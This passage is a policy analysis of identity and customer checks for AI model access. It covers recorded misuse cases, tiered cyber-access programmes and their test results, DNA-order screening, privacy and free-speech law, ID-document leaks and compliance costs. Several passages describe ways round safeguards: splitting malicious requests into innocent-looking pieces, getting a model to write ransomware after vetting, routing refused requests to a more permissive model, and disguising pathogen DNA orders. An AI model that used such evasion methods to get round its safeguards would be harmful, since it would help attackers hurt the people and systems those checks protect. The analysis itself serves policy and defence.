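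Hashing the documents wouldn't solve this, because a nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values and a computer can quickly hash each one until it finds a match. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested for comparing cloud customers, would be safer because each company would learn only which entries appeared on both lists. Two AI companies could use it to find a person both had banned, but not a distiller who hired different people to sign up with each company.

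## Would identity checks prevent other misuse?

Identity checks would probably have stopped few of the attackers that AI companies have described so far. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a dangerous pathogen may need only one account, so a limit on use would not help much either. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a reseller's customer who used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

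Some frauds are an exception because they depend on sending many messages. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If each message counted as one exchange, the studio would have needed nearly 2,400 identities under a limit of 1,000 exchanges a month per verified person.

For misuse on a smaller scale, a check can exclude attackers who can't pass it. It can also deter attackers who could pass but fear that the police would trace the account to them. Finally, it allows selective access, in which a company gives vetted defenders help that it withholds from everyone else. The evidence for selective access is the strongest, though most of it comes from the companies.

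### Who would have passed

The effect of an identity check at sign-up would have varied among the attackers in Anthropic's cases. Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common each kind of attacker is.

Identity checks would not have stopped the political hacker who used stolen API keys, because the keys belonged to existing customers. He attacked 42 organisations, including European political parties and news outlets, and got inside at least 14. He then built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected to a political movement by name. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group also stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Keys that expire quickly would help more than identity checks in such cases. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys even in the lowest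 tier of its cyber programme, but most customers are not in the programme.

Ordinary paying customers would usually pass an identity check. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. He had Claude remove the legal warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic does not mention a false name. An identity check would have confirmed that he was a real person, and a business check might have confirmed that he was a software consultant. A French advertising agency that published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites could presumably have shown its company registration. In both cases, the seller would have needed to know who the customer's clients were.

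The professional scientists are harder to classify. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher worked at a credible institution in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and used an American server and an anonymous email address to hide the location. A strict identity check would probably have exposed the location and led to the account's closure, but because of the country rather than the experiments. Anthropic also banned two researchers who were redesigning toxins and venoms, and again said the reason was that they had evaded its regional restrictions. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country could have passed the check with genuine identity documents.

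Banned users may not stay out for long either. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude, including some who wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The operator was back within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

State groups have the most resources for getting around identity checks. Anthropic describes an espionage operation, probably run from Changsha in China, that targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic bars users in China, so the operators' own documents should have failed a check and they would have needed somebody else's. A Russian group that Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Comparing a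 live face with a document would make stolen records less useful, but an intelligence service can also recruit people or issue its own documents.

### What a name says about intent

Few customers are on a sanctions list, and a link to a suspect institution may reveal little about what a customer intends. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

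The customer may not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which developed biological weapons and employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a scientist could have shown a genuine passport and honestly described the project as he understood it. The requests may not reveal the purpose either. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes. Each task looked mundane on its own, but he was trying to get European goods to Russian government and defence customers despite trade controls.

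Knowing where a user works can be more informative than knowing their name. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic became more suspicious because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic concludes that its classifiers cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical biology, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Those programmes would need information about each user's institution and records of what the user did after joining.

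### Fear of being traced

Nobody appears to have measured how many would-be attackers give up because they would have to identify themselves. Many people in Anthropic's cases hid behind foreign phone numbers, rented servers and rotating accounts. That could mean they feared prosecution, but people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have to hide their location even to use Claude for harmless work.

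Others were careless. One operator linked to ShinyHunters exposed his own server's network address. Another attacker broke into two companies and extorted them, and claimed to have then collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from their bug-bounty programmes. A person building files on religious leaders told Claude that he was an information security officer for the Chinese state. If his own government wanted the work done, he had little reason to worry about an American company's records.

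The French agency had more to fear from being identified, since it could lose its business and was in a country where the police might act. But an identity check would deter it only if the provider would notice the abuse and the agency expected it to.

### Trusted access in practice

Trusted access programmes exempt some users from safeguards that apply to everyone else. Those safeguards block most cyber work on Anthropic's generally available models, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

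Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with the safeguards for each tier, giving the model five attempts at each of ten multi-stage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) give the results:

| Access | Attempts blocked | Operations completed |
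|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| No safeguards, equivalent to Specialized Access | Not applicable | 67.6 percent |

The lower tiers clearly restrict the model, but Red Team users got practically the same help as from a model with no safeguards. If an attacker gets into that tier, Anthropic has to rely on monitoring to catch them and on the remaining blocks on a few extreme actions, such as deploying ransomware.

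The test also doesn't show how well the blocks work against someone who disguises his purpose. Anthropic describes an Iranian attacker who used older Claude models to build malware. Claude refused nine of his ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when he split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. His accounts were free, so an identity check would at least have been an obstacle.

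There is some evidence that the safeguards on the strongest models work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, which only selected organisations could use, or on Fable, which was open to the public for the last two months of the period covered. The lack of cases on Fable suggests that blocking requests may prevent as much misuse as vetting users, though two months is a short time and Anthropic could have missed some. The bird flu researcher had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work, and Anthropic thinks those models gave mostly clerical help.

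Little is known about how well the vetting works. In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Those numbers are targets and don't include refusals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, and says high demand is delaying the Red Team reviews. Refused applicants may try again after seven days. This is fair to honest applicants, who may just need better evidence, but it also gives dishonest ones repeated chances to learn what gets approved.

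The numbers of refusals matter because even a good review can admit attackers and refuse honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom ten are attackers and the rest are honest defenders. If the review rejects 90 percent of the attackers and 5 percent of the defenders, it admits one attacker and refuses about 500 defenders. If a company published its real figures, outsiders could judge whether keeping out the attackers justified refusing that many defenders.

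Security researchers have complained about both errors. Helton, who does authorised attack work, reports in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) that in April Claude's safeguards blocked him when he asked for help studying new settings in Git, a common tool for managing code. He applied to Anthropic's programme, and Anthropic approved him within a few days. He thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust", and he could then get Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware, even though the programme prohibited it.

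His account supports two criticisms, one of Anthropic's safeguards and one of its vetting. If he is the professional he appears to be, Anthropic was right to admit him, and the failure was in the safeguards that should have stopped the ransomware. The speed of his approval is weaker evidence of poor vetting, since a quick review can still be careful. His test also predates the current three tiers, so it doesn't show how well they work.

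Safeguards can also block legitimate users. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its help page that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. Toner told senators in April that many ways of clamping down on distillation and other misuse would probably also flag legitimate activity.

OpenAI and Anthropic first disagreed about how many people to admit. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued that defenders of all sizes needed the tools and that OpenAI should not alone decide who got them. OpenAI opened its programme to vetted federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic kept Mythos within Project Glasswing, its scheme for organisations that secure important software. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing*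 said that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its wider programme and moved closer to OpenAI's approach.

Vetting users doesn't settle what they intend, so a broad programme has to rely partly on the model's own judgment of each request. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws, to be more cautious about users' intentions.

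### What the defenders did with it

Glasswing's partners, a selected group of defenders, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. It rates more than 33,000 of the total as critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from surveys of only some of them, and they sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the real number is higher.

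Repairing flaws is clearly now much slower than finding them. Anthropic's public dashboard shows that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of open-source projects. The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and repaired 629, or about one in eight of those reported. These figures may make repairs look slower than they are, because some of the reports were recent and the 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside review may include false alarms. When it announced a new defence programme in October, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

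These results are a good argument for giving defenders early access, but they are weaker evidence about identity checks, because Anthropic picked most of the early partners itself. A programme that admits thousands of strangers may bring in more useful defenders, but also more people the company would not have chosen.

### When attackers can download a model

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer doesn't have to identify himself to anyone. This is a strong objection to identity checks because some attackers already use such models. According to Anthropic, Mali's surveillance platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant interrupted the design work but did not shut the platform down. A Chinese researcher who built software for suppressing air defences used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. When Claude would refuse a request, the chikungunya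 platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model.

But the same attackers also made an effort to use Claude. The GTG-50020 criminals would probably not have tried to get an unreleased version of it if a free model had been just as useful to them.

How long that advantage lasts is uncertain. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. Both estimates are about a year old and describe general ability. The gap for a particular skill, such as finding flaws in industrial control systems, could be shorter or longer.

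If the gap is still about that size, checks on closed models give defenders a few months before attackers can get similar help without an account. That time can be useful in cybersecurity because flaws fixed during it stay fixed. But judging by the dashboard, defenders are not yet using it well. If a model found a flaw in May and an open-weight model could find it by November, maintainers would have had six months to fix it. Most of the flaws Anthropic reported were still not fixed in November. Checks would therefore be more useful if companies also paid people to write and test fixes.

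Distillation could shorten the delay. Anthropic says its own research found that a student model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects. If the developer releases the student model without the frontier model's safeguards, people whom the frontier company refused can download it. Identity checks that slow distillation may therefore prevent some misuse indirectly, even if they catch no attackers.

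Biological weapons are harder to defend against because people can't be protected quickly from a new virus. Developing and distributing a vaccine could easily take longer than open models take to match closed ones. Checks on model access would still be useful if they delayed or prevented an attack, but they can't be the main defence once an equally capable model is free to download. Developers would have to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon before publishing it, and withhold the most dangerous models. Other companies would also have to control the materials an attacker needs to make the weapon.

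### Checks on people who order DNA

Companies that make DNA to order already run such a control. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen both the genetic sequence ordered and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is, where they work and whether their research explains the order.

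This combination of a content filter and a check on the institution is close to what Anthropic proposes for biology. DNA companies have some advantages over AI companies. An order is a fixed sequence that goes to a physical address, and the company can hold it for several days while somebody makes enquiries. An AI company has to decide in seconds whether to answer a question that a customer can phrase in countless ways. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser can avoid both checks by making short pieces itself.

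DNA screening did poorly when outsiders tested it. In work made public in 2024, a group led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple tricks to disguise fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 companies, 36 of which shipped them. A customer can split a dangerous sequence into pieces, much as the Iranian attacker split his malware, and can also order the pieces from different companies so that none of them sees the whole order.

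In another test, described in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After their developers updated them, the programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

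The second test led to a repair because the developers could see which sequences their software had missed. AI companies could test their vetting similarly by letting an outside group apply for Red Team Access as an invented firm, using a purchased shell company and borrowed certificates. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a test. Anthropic's trials with Opus 5.5 measured what each tier allows, and Helton applied under his own name.

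## What would the checks cost in privacy and free expression?

An identity check lets an AI company connect a person's government ID to a record of what they asked its chatbot. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, divorces and politics as well as code. They often give their reasons in their own words, whereas a bank's records show where a customer sent money but usually not why.

Paying customers could already be identified through their payment cards. The change is greatest for people with free accounts, who could sign up with an email address that didn't identify them. For everyone, the check adds a document number, a date of birth and an image of the face. Forrester expects the checks to help Anthropic connect accounts and follow users' activity more accurately. This is useful against distillers, but it is also the main way the checks reduce everyone else's privacy.

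### Who holds the records and who can demand them

Persona holds the ID images and selfies of Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic holds their conversations. A thief who broke into only one company would get the ID records or the conversations, but not both. Anthropic can link them because its staff can look up ID records on Persona's platform. A court could also link them by ordering both companies to hand over their records.

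Customers can't easily find out how long companies keep their ID records. Persona's policy is to destroy them when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on what its client wants, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers press five identity verification firms on data retention*. Anthropic sets the period for its own users, but its help page doesn't say how long that is, according to ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. How long a company keeps conversations depends on the product and the user's settings, but a court can override both. In 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted.

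Under the Stored Communications Act, American investigators can generally get a customer's name, address and payment details from a communications provider with a subpoena, which no judge has to approve. They generally need a warrant for the content of messages. Persona doesn't carry messages for its clients, so the act may not protect the passport images it holds.

The Constitution may not add much protection for identity records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer had no Fourth Amendment protection for records his bank kept under the Bank Secrecy Act. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant for records of a phone's past locations, even when the phone company holds them, because they reveal so much about a person's life. *Miller* therefore seems the better guide for identity records, but *Carpenter* seems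 the better guide for chat histories, which are arguably even more revealing than location records.

Companies themselves have more freedom to look at users' conversations. The Institute for Law & AI explains that US law restricts providers' access to users' communications but allows exceptions, such as when users consent or the provider is protecting its own rights and property. Users may not realise who reads their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

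### When identity documents leak

In September 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a dark-web service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. He traced them to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks documents for car-rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. The company later admitted that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from April until 2 September, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026). *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company posted its first notice on a page it had told search engines not to list.

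Estimates of the damage differ about tenfold. IDScan.net told the Illinois attorney general that 13 to 15 million people were affected, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). The company called the estimate preliminary, didn't explain its method, and said it hadn't seen all the stolen data. Repeated scans of the same customers might explain part of the difference, but that is a guess.

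IDScan.net has not said how the intruder got in, but it has since restricted access to its APIs, which may be a clue. It had so many scans to lose because it kept every record by default. Customers on its cheapest plan, at $35 a month, could not set up automatic deletion. The next plan, which could delete records on a schedule, cost $65 a month for each device. Biometric Update notes that no public evidence ties this pricing to the breach, but deleting scans earlier would have left fewer for the intruder to copy.

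The stolen scans could also make identity checks less reliable elsewhere. Krebs found his own licence for sale, with infrared and ultraviolet images of the security features that document readers examine. Experts warned that forgers could use such images to make licences that pass automated checks.

A 2025 breach at the chat service Discord involved a practice closer to Anthropic's. Discord says the breach may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor was using to review appeals about their age. Discord blames the contractor, 5CA (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). Cyber Daily reports that a malware researcher known as vx-underground claimed the hackers had 2,185,151 photos. That would be about 31 for each of the 70,000 users, so one of the counts is probably wrong or includes something else.

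Appeals make privacy harder to protect because staff have to see the ID document, so the company can't delete it as soon as software has read it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, an Anthropic spokesman said that the ID requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged, and that it gave them a way to appeal. But Anthropic's help page describes a broader set of triggers, including routine checks.

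The dispute over Persona concerns its software, and no leaked documents have come to light. In February 2026 researchers found 2,456 of Persona's files exposed on a server authorised for US government use, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*. The code described 269 kinds of check, such as comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news reports that link a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that the files were code that every user's device already receives, and that clients choose which checks they need. Persona says the site never held customer data.

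One of the researchers, who writes as celeste, complained that Song's first reply ignored a reference in the findings to "openai-watchlistdb". In another email, Song said that OpenAI does not use Persona's biometrics for watchlists, according to The Blaze. The researchers also asked about an apparent mismatch with OpenAI's stated one-year limit on keeping data, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. Outsiders can't settle these questions from the exposed code because it shows what the software can do but not which features each client has switched on.

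In November six members of Congress asked Persona, IDScan.net and three other companies to explain by 5 January 2027 what they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. Existing laws often require ID scans but not their deletion. Craig Allen Keefner, an industry analyst quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, gives the example of Illinois, where cannabis shops must scan every customer's ID but the law sets no limit on how long they can keep the image. A law requiring AI companies to check IDs could also lack a deletion deadline.

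### The Cato Institute's argument

In November 2026 the Cato Institute challenged each assumption behind mandatory KYC for AI. According to Cato, supporters assume that sellers can recognise risky use, that knowing more about customers would reduce crime, and that gentler measures are not enough. Cato says they also assume that sellers will not collect needless information, or at least will not misuse it, that detection leads to enforcement, and that enforcement serves the common interest. Cato accepts the argument for narrow cases, such as a small group of partners with early access to the most capable models, but says the assumptions fail for AI more broadly.

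It is especially doubtful that sellers can recognise risky use. Cato imagines a hospital system's security tester and a ransomware gang member sending a model the same prompt. BlueDot Impact uses a very similar pair to argue for checks, since only information about the customer could tell the two apart. Cato objects that the criminal will lie, and that checks will "filter for candor, more so than criminality". This is a fair criticism of a form that asks customers to describe their work, but it applies less to Anthropic's Red Team Access, where applicants must prove their professional experience.

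Cato also lists gentler measures: higher penalties for cybercrime, more money for investigators, and better security practices. It wants governments to test these rigorously before turning to KYC. Nobody seems to have done so, though KYC for AI is also untested in that way. Higher penalties would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. Blocking dangerous requests no matter who sends them is more promising, and Anthropic's early results with Fable are some evidence that this works.

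Cato's evidence on enforcement comes from banking. It says banks filed 28 million reports in a single year that led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, or about one for every 100,000 reports. The comparison exaggerates the failure, because the FBI and other agencies also use the reports, and because banks must report large cash transactions even when nothing looks wrong. But Congress shared some of Cato's concern. In 1994 it ordered a cut of at least 30 percent in the reports on cash, and in 2001 it found that the volume of reports was interfering with law enforcement.

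AI companies depend less on the police than banks do. If Anthropic catches a distiller in a country where American subpoenas can't be enforced, it can still close the account. Detection is therefore more useful against distillation than Cato acknowledges, though it is less useful against someone who needed only one answer and already has it.

The IDScan.net breach supports Cato's doubts about how sellers would handle the information they collect. Cato also warns about business records that contain no passports. If a security firm like Ana's tells an AI company which networks it is testing, the file may reveal flaws that her clients have not yet fixed. A thief who stole thousands of these files would have a list of targets.

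Supporters of narrower checks can accept much of this criticism. A provider can count exchanges about as precisely as a bank counts cash, so a check triggered at a set volume avoids having to define "cyber-related" work. Forrester adds that someone who wants a summary of a sports team's strategy has no more need to show ID than someone using a search engine. For computing power, Allison and Triolo noted in 2024 that officials could defend the draft cloud rule because it would at first affect only the few foreign companies able to train the most advanced models.

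The two sides disagree mainly about whether a narrow rule would stay narrow. Cato expects companies facing penalties for missing a risky customer to flag every borderline case. That seems likely if the law relies on a vague category, but less likely if it sets a numerical threshold.

### Speech and data-protection law

The First Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't prevent Anthropic from asking for ID on its own initiative. But a law requiring the checks could be challenged. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for distributing unsigned leaflets about a school tax.

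A chatbot user mostly receives information, so *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is a closer comparison. The law in that case required people to return a card to the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court struck the law down, partly because people would hesitate to put their names to a request for such material. Cato predicts the same reaction from journalists, academics and security researchers, who often ask models how attacks work. It says many will stop asking or move to foreign and open-weight models if they think the government may review their questions, but it doesn't measure how many.

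The government could rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. But Texas was protecting children from material they have no right to see, whereas adults have a right to most of what a chatbot can tell them. A law that required ID for every conversation would probably fail in court. One that covered only accounts sending a million requests, or only help with working attack code, would be easier to defend because it would affect far fewer people.

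Laws on biometric data also apply to checks that companies choose to make. Illinois requires written notice, a published schedule for deleting the data and a written release from the user. *Not Just A Selfie* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026), an article on a case against xAI, explains that users can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A similar proposed class action accuses Anthropic of scanning faces without saying in writing how long it would keep the data (Hanson, *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures*, 2026). The plaintiff says he had to upload his driving licence to get his account back and that Anthropic then photographed him through his device's camera (Sostav, *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей*). No court has yet tested these allegations.

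In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception for an AI company is explicit consent, which the user must give freely. Users have a real choice if they can take a video call with staff instead of submitting a selfie, but arguably not if refusing the selfie means losing an account containing two years of work.

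The GDPR also limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose. A company needs only a customer's country of residence to exclude residents of Russia. It needs an identifier that stays the same across accounts, though not necessarily a name, to stop one person from opening fifty of them. It needs a name to help the police find an attacker. A company that claims all three purposes for every user could justify collecting almost everything, so a regulator would have to ask which purposes apply to an ordinary customer.

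Reporting foreign customers to the US government would raise further objections. Allison and Triolo compared the draft cloud rule to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that makes it easier for American courts to get data stored overseas and caused a political backlash in France. They thought European privacy campaigners might use the cloud checks to challenge the legal basis for sending personal data to the United States.

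### Who would be wrongly shut out

If a check wrongly rejects 1 percent of 100 million honest users, it excludes a million people. Real error rates can be much higher. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial systems with nearly 4,000 people in the United States, who used their own phones and identity cards. The best system wrongly rejected 10.5 percent and the worst 53.1 percent. The other three rejected between 14 and 16 percent.

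At a 10.5 percent failure rate, 10.5 million of the 100 million users would fail their first attempt. Anthropic allows several attempts and says that a better photograph or a different document solves most problems. If each attempt had an independent 10.5 percent chance of failing, about 116,000 people would fail three times in a row. But someone with a poor camera or a worn licence will probably keep failing for the same reason, so the real number would be higher.

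Some groups would fail the checks more often than others. One of the five systems rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average, although two systems treated all the groups about equally. Fatima and colleagues do not name the companies, so their results can't be tied to Persona specifically. The software may have improved since the tests ended in April 2024, but the results leave out people who gave up partway through, some because of technical problems.

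Other people have no document that the company accepts. Anthropic refuses expired IDs, digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement licence needs another document. Political exiles may be unable to renew their passports without help from the government they fled. Belarus, for example, stopped renewing passports at its embassies in 2023.

AI companies deliberately exclude residents of unsupported countries. This keeps out Chinese developers, but also Chinese dissidents and Iranian journalists who want to translate leaked documents. Until now, such people could sometimes hide their location with a foreign phone number and a rented server. An identity check makes this much harder for them, while an excluded company can pay someone abroad to pass it. A dissident in a supported country might be able to pass the check but be afraid to take it, because the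 state he criticises could hack the company that holds his ID.

### Checking fewer people and keeping less

The simplest remedy is to check only customers who exceed a threshold or ask for sensitive capabilities. If a provider with 100 million users checked 1 percent of them, it would collect a million sets of documents instead of 100 million. At the best system's error rate, about 105,000 honest people would fail at first instead of 10.5 million. But if a distiller kept each account below the threshold, the provider would have no ID records to link them.

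A second remedy is to delete the documents once the customer has passed the check. Intellicheck, which also received the lawmakers' letter, says it permanently deletes face scans within a week. Deletion leaves much less for a thief to steal, but it makes repeat offenders harder to recognise. ID.me, which runs digital identity accounts, keeps biometric data for up to 12 months after a customer closes an account. It says this helps it detect organised groups that keep opening accounts with stolen identities.

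As a compromise, a company could delete the passport image and keep a code calculated from the passport number and a secret key. The code would match if the same passport appeared again. A thief could work out the passport number from an ordinary hash, but to work it out from this code he would also have to steal the key.

With a reusable credential, a customer proves her identity once, to a government or a specialist company, and shows the result to other sellers, so AI companies would no longer need their own copies of her passport. Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* argues that digital driving licences could have prevented a leak like IDScan.net's, because the holder never hands a card to a clerk to scan. But the company that issues the credentials becomes a more valuable target for attackers, and it may be able to see where people use them.

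A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less, because it shows cryptographically that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. Suppose Portugal puts a digitally signed ID on Ana's phone, and an AI company asks whether she lives in a supported country. Her phone computes a proof that it holds an ID with a valid government signature and that the country on it is on the company's list. The company can check the proof without learning her name or even which country she lives in. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) has published a proposal to use such proofs with AI models, an approach it describes as "identity without attribution".

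In the basic version, each proof looks unrelated to the last. If Ana lent her phone to a distiller, he could use it to open 1,000 accounts, and the provider could not tell that they all used one ID. To prevent this, the phone can also compute a code from the provider's name and a secret stored with the ID. OpenAI would see the same code each time Ana signed up, so it could limit her to one account and enforce a ban. Anthropic would see a different code, so the two companies could not use the codes to find people both had banned.

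| Method | Can one provider link a person's accounts? | Can providers compare customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Full ID records kept | Yes, unless the person borrows another identity | Yes, if the law allows it |
| Check only above a threshold | Not through ID below the threshold | Only for customers they have checked |
| Documents deleted, nothing else kept | No | No |
| Documents deleted, keyed code kept | Yes, if the person uses the same document | Only if they share a key |
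| Reusable credential with a fixed number | Yes | Yes, and more easily than with passport images |
| Zero-knowledge proof, basic version | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof with a code for each provider | Yes | No |

A provider could still connect accounts through their behaviour, payments or network addresses. The last method in the table would suit a limit on exchanges per person, since the provider needs to know only whether two accounts belong to the same person. It would do much less to deter an attacker, because the provider would have no name to give the police. A scheme could let the issuer reveal the name when a court orders it, but the issuer would then hold a record that governments could demand. No proof can prevent people from identifying themselves through what they type, as Ana would if she pasted her CV into a conversation.

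## What would the checks do to competition and research?

Comparing a passport with a selfie costs an AI company very little. Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* lists the check at $1.50, plus 50 cents to look up an American's Social Security number. Persona, the contractor that OpenAI and Anthropic use, charges $250 a month for 500 checks and $1.50 for each further one, according to *Identity Verification Pricing Comparison and Alternatives*, an October 2026 survey by its competitor Trust Swiftly. The rest of a KYC check costs much more, because people have to trace companies' owners, monitor accounts and decide how to handle suspicious ones. Small sellers have fewer customers to spread these costs across. The checks can also give large AI developers useful information about customers who might become rivals.

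### What a seller would pay

Estimates of the cost of checking a company range from tens of dollars to several thousand. For its 2024 draft cloud rule, the US Commerce Department assumed that each check would take a provider's employee 20 minutes on average and cost about $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, called Commerce's cost estimates unrealistic. It cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. Global banks in that survey reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each review and taking 31 to 210 days.

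Twenty minutes is too short to trace ownership through three countries. But a global bank's corporate clients need far more checking than someone who rents a small server. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 banks of different sizes. The banks spent an average of $15 on due diligence for each new account, with a range of $5 to $44, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*. The average is well below Commerce's figure.

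The cost depends heavily on which customers a company investigates. An AI company with 100,000 business customers would spend $1.5 million to check them all at GAO's average and $450 million at the top of Fenergo's range. If it paid the higher price only for its 2,000 heaviest users, it would spend $9 million on them.

Monitoring adds a cost for as long as the account is open. Commerce assumed that each cloud provider would spend about 330 hours a year running its programme, roughly a sixth of a full-time job. In Fenergo's survey, nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time KYC staff. An AI company's staffing needs would probably fall between those of the cloud providers and the banks. If its detection software flagged 108,900 of 10 million accounts, as in the earlier false-alarm example, and each took 20 minutes to review, the work would fill about 18 full-time jobs.

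### Why small sellers would pay more

One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the programme in the draft rule. The coalition opposed the rule, so the estimate may be high. A company that needed only passport checks could buy them from Stripe without building much itself.

The table shows how such costs might fall on two aggregators in the first year. All the figures are illustrative except the $1.50 check and the coalition's $1 million.

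| Cost in the first year | Aggregator with 5,000 customers | Aggregator with 5 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at $1.50 each | $7,500 | $7.5 million |
| Building the system | $1 million | $5 million |
| Review staff at $150,000 each | $150,000 (one person) | $6 million (40 people) |
| Total | About $1.16 million | $18.5 million |
| Cost per customer | About $230 | $3.70 |

If both aggregators keep 5 percent of what their customers spend on models, each customer of the smaller one would have to spend about $4,600 to cover the cost of the check, compared with $74 at the larger one.

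Banks show a similar but less extreme pattern. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimates that compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks in its sample and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. But one community bank spent only 0.4 percent, less than either of the two largest, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020). GAO warns that its results don't represent banks in general.

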